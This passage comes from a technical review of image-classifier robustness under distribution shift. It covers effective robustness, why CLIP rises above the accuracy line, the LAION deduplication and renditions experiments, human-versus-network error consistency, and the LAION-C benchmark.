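Effective robustness can also be high for a model that an intervention has made worse. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, which is how much the intervention changes the model's accuracy on the shifted images. For example, networks trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of the video tests, which scores each model on the worst of several similar frames. But their relative robustness was −8.5 points, because the training had reduced their overall accuracy so much.

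### Robustness to corruptions transferred poorly

The testbed included 86 models intended to be robust, through augmentation, adversarial training or a changed architecture. Many had high effective robustness on artificial corruptions, but this correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24). For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. A few corruptions, such as changed brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on new photographs better than the average did, but training on them produced no substantial gain on those photographs.

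More training data helped, though unevenly. The best case was a very large network trained partly on 300 million images from a Google collection. Its accuracy fell by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, instead of the 8.6 points the line predicted. Another network trained on the same collection did slightly worse than the line predicted.

Drawings and paintings were an exception. Taori and colleagues found that the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, and one adversarially trained network reached 22.7. *The Many Faces of Robustness* likewise reports that artificial augmentation improved accuracy on ImageNet-R and on photographs with real blur. These methods may help with drawings and paintings because, like many corrupted pictures, they lack fine texture. But no method in *The Many Faces of Robustness* helped consistently across its tests.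 A brain-inspired network that does well on ImageNet-C might therefore do better on drawings, but there is no good reason to expect the same on new photographs without testing it.

### Where the line holds and where it breaks

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how general the pattern is. They trained more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures. Besides ImageNet and CIFAR-10, they used satellite images, photographs from wildlife cameras and rendered images of household objects.

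Models fell almost exactly on the line for a remake of CIFAR-10 (R² = 0.997), CIFAR-10 pictures with added fog (0.990) and satellite images from later years (0.984). Training for longer, changing the settings or using less data from the same source moved models along the line but not off it. The fit was looser on wildlife photographs from new cameras, with an R² of 0.88 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch. These two groups followed different lines.

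On some shifts the line broke down:

- In Camelyon17, models look for tumours in tissue samples, and the test samples come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one.
- With Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 pictures, R² was only 0.44.
- On a version of the wildlife data that divided the training and test pictures differently, the trend was also less regular.

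A simple theory accounts for some of this. Miller and colleagues treat each image as a point in a space with d dimensions. There are two classes, which form round clouds of spread σ centred on opposite points. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and it also moves the centres by an amount β in a random direction. For any classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary and was trained without knowledge of that direction,

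Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit, a rescaling much like the logit. The error in this approximation is at most of the order of β / (γσ√d). It shrinks as d grows because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the one direction that the classifier uses. Every such classifier then suffers in the same way, and their accuracies fall on one line.

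The theory also suggests two ways a model might leave the line. First, the shift can change the shape of the clouds. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, but ordinary Gaussian noise adds the same variation in every direction. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Second, the training data can contain information about the direction of the shift, which can put a model above the line. Web pictures that include drawings, for example, give a network such information about ImageNet-Sketch.

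### Why CLIP rose above the line

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but CLIP lost only about 6. The table compares results across all five sets, using accuracies published by Crabbé and colleagues. "Zero-shot" means that CLIP classified the pictures without any training on ImageNet, and "fine-tuned" means that it was then trained further on ImageNet. The last two columns are calculated from the fitted line above.

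| Network and training | ImageNet (%) | Five shifted sets (%) | Predicted (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 70 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP zero-shot | 60 | 44 | 23 | 21 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP fine-tuned | 76 | 43 | 35 | 8 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 80 | 41 | 39 | 2 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP zero-shot | 68 | 60 | 29 | 31 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP fine-tuned | 81 | 55 | 40 | 15 |

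CLIP training moves both the CNN and the transformer from close to the line to well above it. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised the ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 16 points but lowered its accuracy on shifted images by one point, so what the model learned from fine-tuning was useful only on ImageNet.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the captions used in training, the phrases used in testing, the contrastive loss (the training rule that pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart), the number of training images, and their source.

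Captions were an obvious possible explanation for CLIP's robustness. To isolate their effect, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one ResNet-50 on these pictures and texts with CLIP's method, and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

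Fang and colleagues also ran the opposite test, using a varied collection of pictures and almost no language. They first trained a network on the pictures in YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, without using the captions. For this they used SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to give similar outputs to two altered versions of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which produced 1.7 million labelled pictures, and trained an ordinary classifier on those, so the network never learned from sentences. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. Fang and colleagues conclude that language helps indirectly, by letting researchers use varied web pictures without labelling them by hand.

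The test phrases and the contrastive loss explained little of CLIP's robustness. In more than a hundred experiments with different phrases, some phrases raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Replacing some of the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet with several contrastive methods that used no text stayed near the line.

The evidence against training-set size as an explanation is less direct. Taori and colleagues cut ImageNet to as little as one thirty-second of its size without changing effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But all their sets were smaller than ImageNet, and they acknowledged that size might matter beyond some threshold. Later work on CLIP with 4 to 57 million images found no such threshold in that range.

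The remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness is the source of its training images, which Fang and colleagues describe as a more diverse training distribution. Their experiments show convincingly that the choice of image collection affects robustness. But they compared whole collections, which differ in many ways, so they could not tell whether CLIP benefits from variety in general or from having seen pictures like those in the tests.

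Crabbé and colleagues looked for signs of the difference inside 39 models. They found that in many robust CLIP models, a few units in the last layer are far more active than the rest. They measured this with kurtosis, which is about 3 when activity follows a bell curve and higher when there are extreme values. None of the non-robust models had a value much above 3. In one CoCa model, which is related to CLIP, fine-tuning lowered the kurtosis from 12.0 to 3.6 and the effective robustness from 24 to 14 points. A high value may therefore help identify a robust model when no shifted test pictures are available, but some robust models lack it, and nobody has shown that these units cause the robustness.

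### Removing lookalikes, then removing drawings

LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web pictures, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for the ImageNet training set. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that a CLIP model trained on LAION was right on 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in its training data and 35% of those with no close match.

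They then removed the lookalikes from LAION and trained CLIP again on the rest. They measured how similar two pictures are by comparing the lists of numbers that an existing CLIP model produces for them. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in the ImageNet training set and deleted every LAION picture that was closer to the test picture than that one. The remaining LAION pictures were therefore no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet's training pictures are.

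Deleting the training pictures that resembled ImageNet-Sketch, 8.3 million of about 201 million, lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. The new model's clean accuracy was 68.3%. At that level the ImageNet line predicts only about 14% on sketches, so the model was still some 30 points above the line. Deleting 5.7 million pictures that resembled ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. Removing lookalikes of all the test sets together changed accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet by about one point or less.

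Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's success. But the procedure deleted a sketch only if it resembled a particular test picture, and millions of other sketches remained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether CLIP could learn to recognize sketches of dogs from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

A year later, many of the same researchers reached a different conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They estimate that at least 6.4% of the pictures in the pruned collection were still renditions, and this time they tried to remove them all. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether fine texture was present, and used these labels to train classifiers to sort the whole collection. They set the thresholds so that about 98% of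 the pictures accepted into a group belonged there. The result was LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million drawings, paintings and similar images. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets, where these made up more than 5% of several sets.

They then trained CLIP on collections of equal size, with these results on the cleaned tests:

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Natural test sets (%) | Rendition test sets (%) |
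|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. The photographs-only collection also excludes ambiguous pictures, such as collages, and their absence might have caused the loss. The middle row controls for this, and there adding clear renditions was enough to restore the lost accuracy. The loss was about the same at every training size from 4 to 57 million pictures, so more photographs alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

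Photographs did help a little with drawings, as a network trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. The two experiments suggest that CLIP can apply what it has learned about drawings to new subjects, but only if its training data includes drawings. This is useful, but less impressive than recognising drawings after training only on photographs, which is what ImageNet-Sketch tests in networks trained on ImageNet.

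In the same study, however, CLIP trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness on new photographs (ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A) as CLIP trained on the full mixture. Drawings in the training data therefore cannot explain CLIP's advantage on these datasets.

### Is ImageNet a fair reference for CLIP?

Effective robustness compares a model's score on shifted images with its score on familiar ones. ImageNet pictures are familiar to a network trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on a different collection. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue that this mismatch creates much of CLIP's apparent advantage.

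One study compared ImageNet networks with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. When ImageNetV2 accuracy was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line. When it was plotted against accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures, the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models' line. Each group seemed more robust when the reference pictures came from the other group's training source, because it scored lower on those pictures and was therefore predicted to score lower on ImageNetV2.

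Shi and colleagues therefore used both references at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two, the prediction is

logit(shifted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b,

which describes a plane instead of a line. For CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION pictures, average effective robustness over four shifted sets fell from 5.96 points to zero. For those trained on YFCC it fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The plane also fitted much better. On ImageNet-R, one reference explained 22% of the variation among the ImageNet and LAION models, and two explained 98%.

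These averages are less impressive than they look because Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to the same models they then tested, which pulls the results towards zero. Their check on models left out of the fit is more persuasive. For publicly available CLIP models trained on LAION, the average advantage fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

CLIP's advantage in the score disappears with the second reference, although CLIP is just as accurate on sketches. LAION contains many renditions, so a reference test drawn from it probably measures skill with drawings as well as with photographs. Subtracting its effect then also subtracts some of what CLIP learned from drawings, which is consistent with the 2024 experiment. Whether this adjustment is appropriate depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a classifier for a mixture of photographs and drawings can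 use the accuracy figures, and CLIP's are higher. Judging whether a training method copes with unfamiliar kinds of picture requires knowing what the model has already seen, which is often impossible because companies such as OpenAI keep their training sets private.

Shi and colleagues don't intend the two-reference score to replace the original one for models that share a training set. Most brain-inspired networks learn from ImageNet alone, so researchers can compare them with the ordinary ImageNet line.

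## People and networks on the same degraded images

A network's loss of accuracy on noisy or foggy photographs is hard to judge without knowing how well people do on the same pictures. If people can still name the object, a better system is possible, but if they can't, the picture may no longer contain enough information for any design to succeed. Researchers at the University of Tübingen made the best-known comparisons, and between 2018 and 2021 they saw the best networks catch up with people in accuracy but still make different mistakes.

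### Twelve degradations in 2018

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared students with three CNNs trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. Few people can tell apart ImageNet's more than a hundred dog breeds, so the task used 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car, chair and oven. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, then a noise mask covered the same spot for 200 milliseconds, and the participant had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. The researchers used the short exposure and the mask to limit how much people could benefit from feedback in the brain, because the three networks have only forward connections. They added up each network's probabilities for the ImageNet classes within each category and took the category with the highest total as its answer.

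There were twelve experiments, each with its own degradation:

- Two changed only the colours, by removing them or replacing them with their opposites.
- Four lowered the contrast, added uniform noise (a random amount within fixed limits at every pixel), blurred the picture, or removed everything except fine detail.
- One rotated the picture.
- Two altered the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to an image. Power equalisation gave these patterns the same strengths in every picture, and phase noise shifted their positions at random.
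- Three used "eidolons", which displace small parts of the picture and so scramble it to varying degrees.

Most degradations came in seven or eight strengths. With five or six participants in most experiments, the researchers collected 82,880 answers.

People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed, but people did better on the other ten degradations. Geirhos and colleagues describe the human lead as small for low contrast, power equalisation and phase noise, and larger for uniform noise, blur, images with only fine detail left, rotation and all three eidolons. In strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every image, while people's answers stayed spread fairly evenly over the 16 categories.

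The researchers then trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on degraded pictures. These networks, which Wichmann and Geirhos discuss in their review, easily beat people on a distortion they were trained on but hardly improved on others. Networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance (6.25%) on uniform noise, and vice versa. Two more networks were each trained on every distortion except one of these two noises. They reached only 11% to 14% on the noise left out, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it. But Rusak and colleagues later found that training with well-tuned Gaussian noise also helps with corruptions that are not noise.

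Most participants had presumably never seen an eidolon or a phase-scrambled photograph either, so their results are good evidence that a visual system can handle many distortions without practising on each one.

### Which models caught up by 2021

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 human observers, who gave 85,120 answers. They used new measurements for the twelve degradations and added five tests: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Unlike in 2018, several people saw the same images, so the researchers could compare errors image by image.

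The best models matched or beat people on most of the 17 tests. ViT-L, a large vision transformer trained on 14 million images, averaged 73.3%, above the human average. Noisy Student, a CNN that learned partly from 300 million images labelled by another network, beat people by a wide margin. The last column of the table, explained below, measures agreement with people's errors.

| Model | Training images | Average accuracy (%) | Error consistency with people |
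|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9 | 0.169 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3 | 0.206 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 400 million | 70.8 | 0.281 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8 | 0.237 |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7 | 0.211 |
| BiT ResNet-50 | 14 million | 65.4 | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1.3 million | 50.1 | 0.240 |
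| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4 | 0.165 |

The main thing the successful models had in common was a large training set. The clearest evidence comes from the three ResNet-50 networks with ordinary labels or web data, where accuracy rose from 55.9% to 65.4% and 67.7% while the architecture stayed nearly the same. Across all 52 models, training data mattered far more than architecture, as Wichmann and Geirhos also report. The one notable exception was a ViT-L that averaged 70.6%, close to CLIP, although the paper lists it as trained on ImageNet alone.

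Other changes in training helped less. Most networks that learned without labels did no better than ordinary ones. SimCLR was the exception. It did well on noise, low contrast and fine detail, but a network trained with labels and the same data augmentation did just as well. Adversarial training lowered accuracy, and more of it lowered accuracy further.

The transformer version of CLIP came close to people, but the ResNet-50 version did poorly on most of the tests. Yet CLIP training had raised a ResNet-50 far above the line for ImageNet models on drawings and new photographs. A network can therefore be robust to natural shifts but weak against noise and blur.

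### Do people and networks fail on the same images?

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to measure this. It considers only whether each answer is right or wrong. If the two observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the share of images on which they agree by chance (both right or both wrong) is

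c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If c_obs is the share on which they actually agree, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

It is 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, 1 when they succeed and fail on exactly the same images, and negative when they agree less often than expected by chance.

Suppose two observers each get 80 out of 100 images right. By chance they are both right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, so they agree on 68%. If they in fact agree on 80%, then

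κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

In this case they share 10 of their 20 errors, compared with the 4 expected by chance.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more intuitive interpretation. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the same agreement. For example, a κ of 0.375 corresponds to copying 37.5% of the answers.

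In the 2020 experiments, people agreed with one another well beyond chance about which pictures were difficult. CNNs agreed with one another even more, but their agreement with people was close to zero on edge drawings and cue-conflict images. CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system, made much the same errors as an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs probably use very different strategies.

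By 2021, average error consistency with people ranged from 0.138 to 0.281 across the 52 models, with CLIP the highest. Klein and colleagues put human–human agreement roughly 0.2 above human–model agreement, which implies a human–human value of around 0.4. More accurate models did not reliably agree more with people. Noisy Student was the most accurate model but had lower error consistency with people than ResNet-50, and the strongest adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy while raising its agreement with people.

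The average also hides differences between tests. More accurate models made more human-like errors on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images, but not on the other twelve tests. On sketches, the best models agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other.

Networks' mistakes may depend more on their training images than on their architecture. On sketches, error consistency was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two CNNs of different design, and 0.67 between ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer. It was only 0.44 between two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary ImageNet and the other on its stylised version. On edge drawings, the three figures were 0.68, 0.41 and 0.10. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that flexible networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, meaning cues that predict the label in the training set but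 fail elsewhere. If so, a brain-inspired architecture trained on ImageNet may still make many of the same mistakes as an ordinary network.

Error consistency cannot be high when two observers differ greatly in accuracy. If one is right on 90% of images and the other on 60%, they can agree on at most 70%, while chance gives 58%, so κ cannot exceed 0.12 / 0.42, or about 0.29. A network much more accurate than people therefore scores lower partly because of its accuracy. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing pictures that people get right about half the time, since κ then gives the share of copied answers whatever the network's accuracy.

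The values are also noisy. In simulations with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, as large as the gap between people and models. Averaging over many tests reduces the noise, and the general gap between people and networks remained when Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data. Many differences between models were not statistically significant, so the small differences in the table are weak evidence that the models differ.

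Error consistency also does not take into account which wrong answer an observer gives. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, used this information to reanalyze the 2018 and 2021 data with 18 networks. From the categories each observer confused, they estimated a curve of how much information the observer would need to keep its errors below a given level. The curve's shape shows whether errors build up gradually as information is lost or appear abruptly past some point. People's curves were smoother than those of most networks, even after adjustment for accuracy. CLIP's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, but its curve was steeper and bent more sharply. Vision transformers were the only family whose curves bent no more sharply than people's.

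### Corruption from barely visible to total

The Tübingen experiments used a few fixed strengths of each distortion. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, object that such settings do not correspond well to what people see. Brightening a dark photograph may make the object clearer, while the same adjustment can wash out a bright one. They therefore measured how much each picture had visibly suffered, using visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the information a person could extract from the original survives in the altered version. Visible damage is

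Δ = max(0, 1 − VIF),

which is 0 for an undamaged picture and 1 when no information survives.

On this scale, ImageNet-C has large gaps. Its Gaussian-noise images cover only 44% of the range, with almost none below 0.5, and its motion-blurred images cover 33%. Two of the networks scored almost the same on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but one was clearly better once the test included milder noise.

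Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 participants through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and tested them and 21 networks on 14 corruptions. They kept the 16 categories, the 200-millisecond exposure and the mask. For each corruption they drew one curve of accuracy against visible damage for people and one for each network, and calculated

human-relative robustness = 1 − (average human lead) / (average human accuracy).

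The score compares people's average lead over the network with their average accuracy. Both averages cover the whole range of damage, and the lead counts as zero wherever the network is ahead. If people's accuracy averages 80% and their lead averages 20 percentage points, the score is 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 0.75. A score of 1 means that the network is at least as accurate as people at every level of damage. A separate score measures how far the network exceeds people's accuracy at the levels where it is ahead.

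No network matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and the gaps were largest for blur. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.64 on median blur (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood), 0.57 on glass blur and 0.52 on frost. Vision transformers, including DINOv2, came closest to people overall. On Gaussian noise, the three best networks overtook people only when damage exceeded about 0.85. At that level, people's accuracy was falling quickly, but the networks could still extract some information.

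From these results, Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap is larger than earlier tests showed. Part of the difference from 2021 comes from a stricter standard, under which a network can beat people on average and still score below 1, because a lead in heavy noise does not make up for a shortfall in mild noise. The two studies also used different corruptions, and the 2025 comparison did not include Noisy Student. In both studies, people were more robust than the models to blur, which was one of the five tests on which people led in 2021.

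The study also helps explain the failed transfer between noise types found in 2018. People's curves for Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise were statistically indistinguishable, and so were their curves for five kinds of blur. But when the noise was heavy, the networks did better with uniform than with Gaussian noise, although people found the two equally difficult.

### Ranking distortions by how hard people find them

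Visible damage is still only an indirect measure of difficulty, because a formula calculates it from the pixels. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), Xu, Dickens and colleagues instead rank distortions by how much they lower people's accuracy. They used 14 of the 17 tests from 2021 and treated each strength of each distortion as a separate condition. The difficulty score for a condition is

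Δ = (average logit of human accuracy on it − average logit on undistorted pictures) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the logits on undistorted pictures. The average logit on undistorted pictures was 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and s was 0.28. If people's accuracy on some distortion is 70%, its logit is 0.85 and its score is (0.85 − 2.14)/0.28, or −4.6.

Xu and colleagues used a statistical procedure to sort the conditions into four levels of difficulty: little or none, mild, severe, and extreme. They left the extreme group out when comparing models because people performed at chance in it. For the other conditions, they combined error consistency with a second measure of how often two observers choose the same wrong category when both are wrong, also corrected for chance. They then divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one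 another.

Across 31 models, the errors of CNNs were more human-like than those of vision transformers on mild distortions and less human-like on severe ones. The model rankings, significance tests and abstract all support this result, although a sentence in the paper's introduction states the reverse. Vision-language models ranked high on both kinds of distortion. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

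Blur was an exception among the mild distortions, with transformers closer to people than CNNs were. Under severe blur and uniform noise, the CNNs' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortions leave enough texture for CNNs to reach the same answers as people in a different way, and that severe distortions remove that texture. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

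The comparison also does not isolate the effect of architecture. The transformer group includes an EfficientNet, which is a CNN and had a larger training set than most of the others. The CNN group consists of older designs, from VGG to DenseNet. Each condition also had only about four human participants. The change in ranking between mild and severe distortions is better supported than any claim about the effect of the transformer architecture itself.

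### What makes these comparisons unfair

A difference between people and networks may come from the experiment instead of from how they see. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) re-examines an earlier study that cropped and shrunk photographs until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, people's accuracy dropped by 71 percentage points and the models' by only 14, so the earlier researchers concluded that machines lacked features critical for recognition. But they had chosen the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues instead used a network to find the smallest crops it could recognise, its confidence in the right answer fell by 99 points at the last step. The network was just as sensitive to losing a little information, but it depended on different parts of the picture.

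Exposure time is a more common problem. People get only one glance at a picture that is shown for 200 milliseconds and then masked, while a network receives every pixel and has no equivalent time limit. The Tübingen researchers acknowledge that people might do better with more time, so the 2021 result shows only that the best models beat people who get a single glance. Because the mask also limits feedback in the brain, these data are a reasonable standard for networks with only forward connections, but they may understate what a network with feedback could achieve.

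Because the test uses only 16 categories, mistaking one dog breed for another does not count as an error, so these accuracies cannot be compared with ordinary ImageNet scores. Researchers also have to convert the network's 1,000 probabilities into 16. In 2018 they added up the probabilities within each category, which favours categories that contain many classes. If a network gives 0.4% to each of 100 dog breeds and 30% to a category with a single class, "dog" totals 40% and becomes the network's answer. This may have contributed to ResNet-152's tendency to answer "dog" or "bird" for phase-scrambled pictures, though the 2018 paper reports that the number of training pictures per category does not fully explain such tendencies. In 2021 the researchers averaged the probabilities instead, which corrects for the number of classes. In the same example, "dog" would score 0.4% and the single-class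 category, with 30%, would be the answer.

The Tübingen laboratory tested few people but controlled the screen, viewing distance and timing. Shen and colleagues tested thousands of people on their own computers, which gives a better estimate of the average person but less control over these conditions. They excluded participants who failed checks of attention and understanding. Any remaining carelessness would lower the human scores, so it is unlikely to explain why people outperformed the networks.

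Averaging over severities can hide differences between people and networks. If people score 90% under mild noise and 30% under heavy noise, and a network scores 70% and 50%, both average 60%, though they differ by 20 points at each level. The average also depends on which levels the researchers include. The 2021 scores omit the undistorted pictures and every condition in which people averaged below 20%. This is sensible for comparing errors, since guesses carry little information, but it also excludes conditions in which a network might still recognise the object. Xu and colleagues found that people's patterns of confusion depended much more on a condition's difficulty than on the type of distortion, which is another reason to analyse mild and severe versions separately.

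Experience is the hardest difference between people and networks to remove. Adults have spent decades looking at blurred, dim and foggy scenes, while ImageNet contains mostly clear photographs. People's lead over ImageNet-trained networks on blur may therefore partly reflect practice. For this reason, some researchers train networks on noise and blur as a model of human learning. Practice gives people less of an advantage on eidolons and phase noise, but they still outperformed the networks of 2018 on both.

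Networks trained on web pictures may have already seen some of the test distortions, and nobody knows exactly which ones. Geirhos and colleagues think CLIP probably saw more greyscale and low-contrast pictures in training than ImageNet networks did, but is unlikely to have seen many eidolons or cue-conflict images. LAION-C is designed to avoid this problem, and the best models now match or beat people on it.

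## LAION-C: a test on which the best models match people

Researchers built ImageNet-C to test networks trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are mostly clear. Many newer models are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, many of them blurred, grainy or heavily compressed. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that a model was trained on similar distortions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tests both models and people on distortions designed to be rare even on the web.

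### How web pictures weaken the older test

Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found the same problem with drawings and other renditions. They estimated that these make up about 14% of deduplicated LAION, compared with about 1% of the ImageNet training set.

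Networks trained on computer-generated pictures provide indirect evidence that such exposure matters. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs classified 47.6% of motion-blurred pictures correctly, compared with 5.6% for one trained on synthetic pictures. With JPEG compression, the figures were 47.0% and 7.1%. The paper attributes these gaps to blur and compression defects that are already present in real photographs but absent from synthetic ones. This is plausible, although synthetic pictures also differ from real ones in other ways.

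Seeing corrupted images in training does not make a model fully robust to them. *Uniformity First* (2025) reports that a CLIP model trained on LAION still lost accuracy on ImageNet-C, even when the text prompt named the corruption. ImageNet-C can therefore still measure how well a model handles noise or blur, but it is a poor test of whether a web-trained model can handle something new.

### Six artificial distortions

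LAION-C has six distortions, each at five intensities:

- **Mosaic** replaces each small tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways, separates the colour channels and adds horizontal lines.
- **Vertical Lines** redraws the picture as short, slightly bent strokes, each in the average colour of the area it covers.
- **Geometric Shapes** scatters 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures over the picture.
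- **Stickers** covers the picture with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- **Luminance Checkerboard** divides the picture into a 14 × 14 grid and changes the brightness of its cells in a checkerboard pattern.

Li and colleagues chose these distortions to test different abilities. Mosaics and stickers contain misleading detail, so the viewer has to take in the whole picture. Glitches and vertical lines destroy texture. Geometric shapes require the viewer to recognise a partly hidden object, and the checkerboard requires adjusting to local brightness, which the early visual system does well.

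To check that the new pictures were less familiar than ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues compared each set with LAION using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A CLIP-trained vision transformer turned every picture into a list of numbers, called its features. For two sets of pictures,

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where μ is a set's average feature list, Σ is the table of how its features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. Two sets with the same averages and the same variation have a distance of zero. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

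LAION-C was also harder for models, which Li and colleagues treat as further evidence of unfamiliarity. This argument is weaker, because a distortion that removes information can be difficult even if it is familiar. The FID compares whole collections, so it could miss a small number of similar pictures. Even a few could matter, since Mintun and colleagues found that networks learn well from rare examples. People do post photo mosaics and glitch art online, and Li and colleagues based their Glitched program on a publicly available tool. LAION-C is probably much less familiar to these models than ImageNet-C, but nobody can guarantee that it is entirely new.

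### Accuracy by distortion

The test contains 131,040 pictures, made from 273 ImageNet validation photographs in each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and tool. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on it. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two multimodal models (which accept both pictures and text), on 48,000 of the pictures.

Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on a category. They practised beforehand on other distortions and earned a bonus for high accuracy. Results in the table are averages over the five intensities. The best model listed is the highest scorer among the 16 vision models with detailed published results and the two multimodal models.

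| Distortion | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
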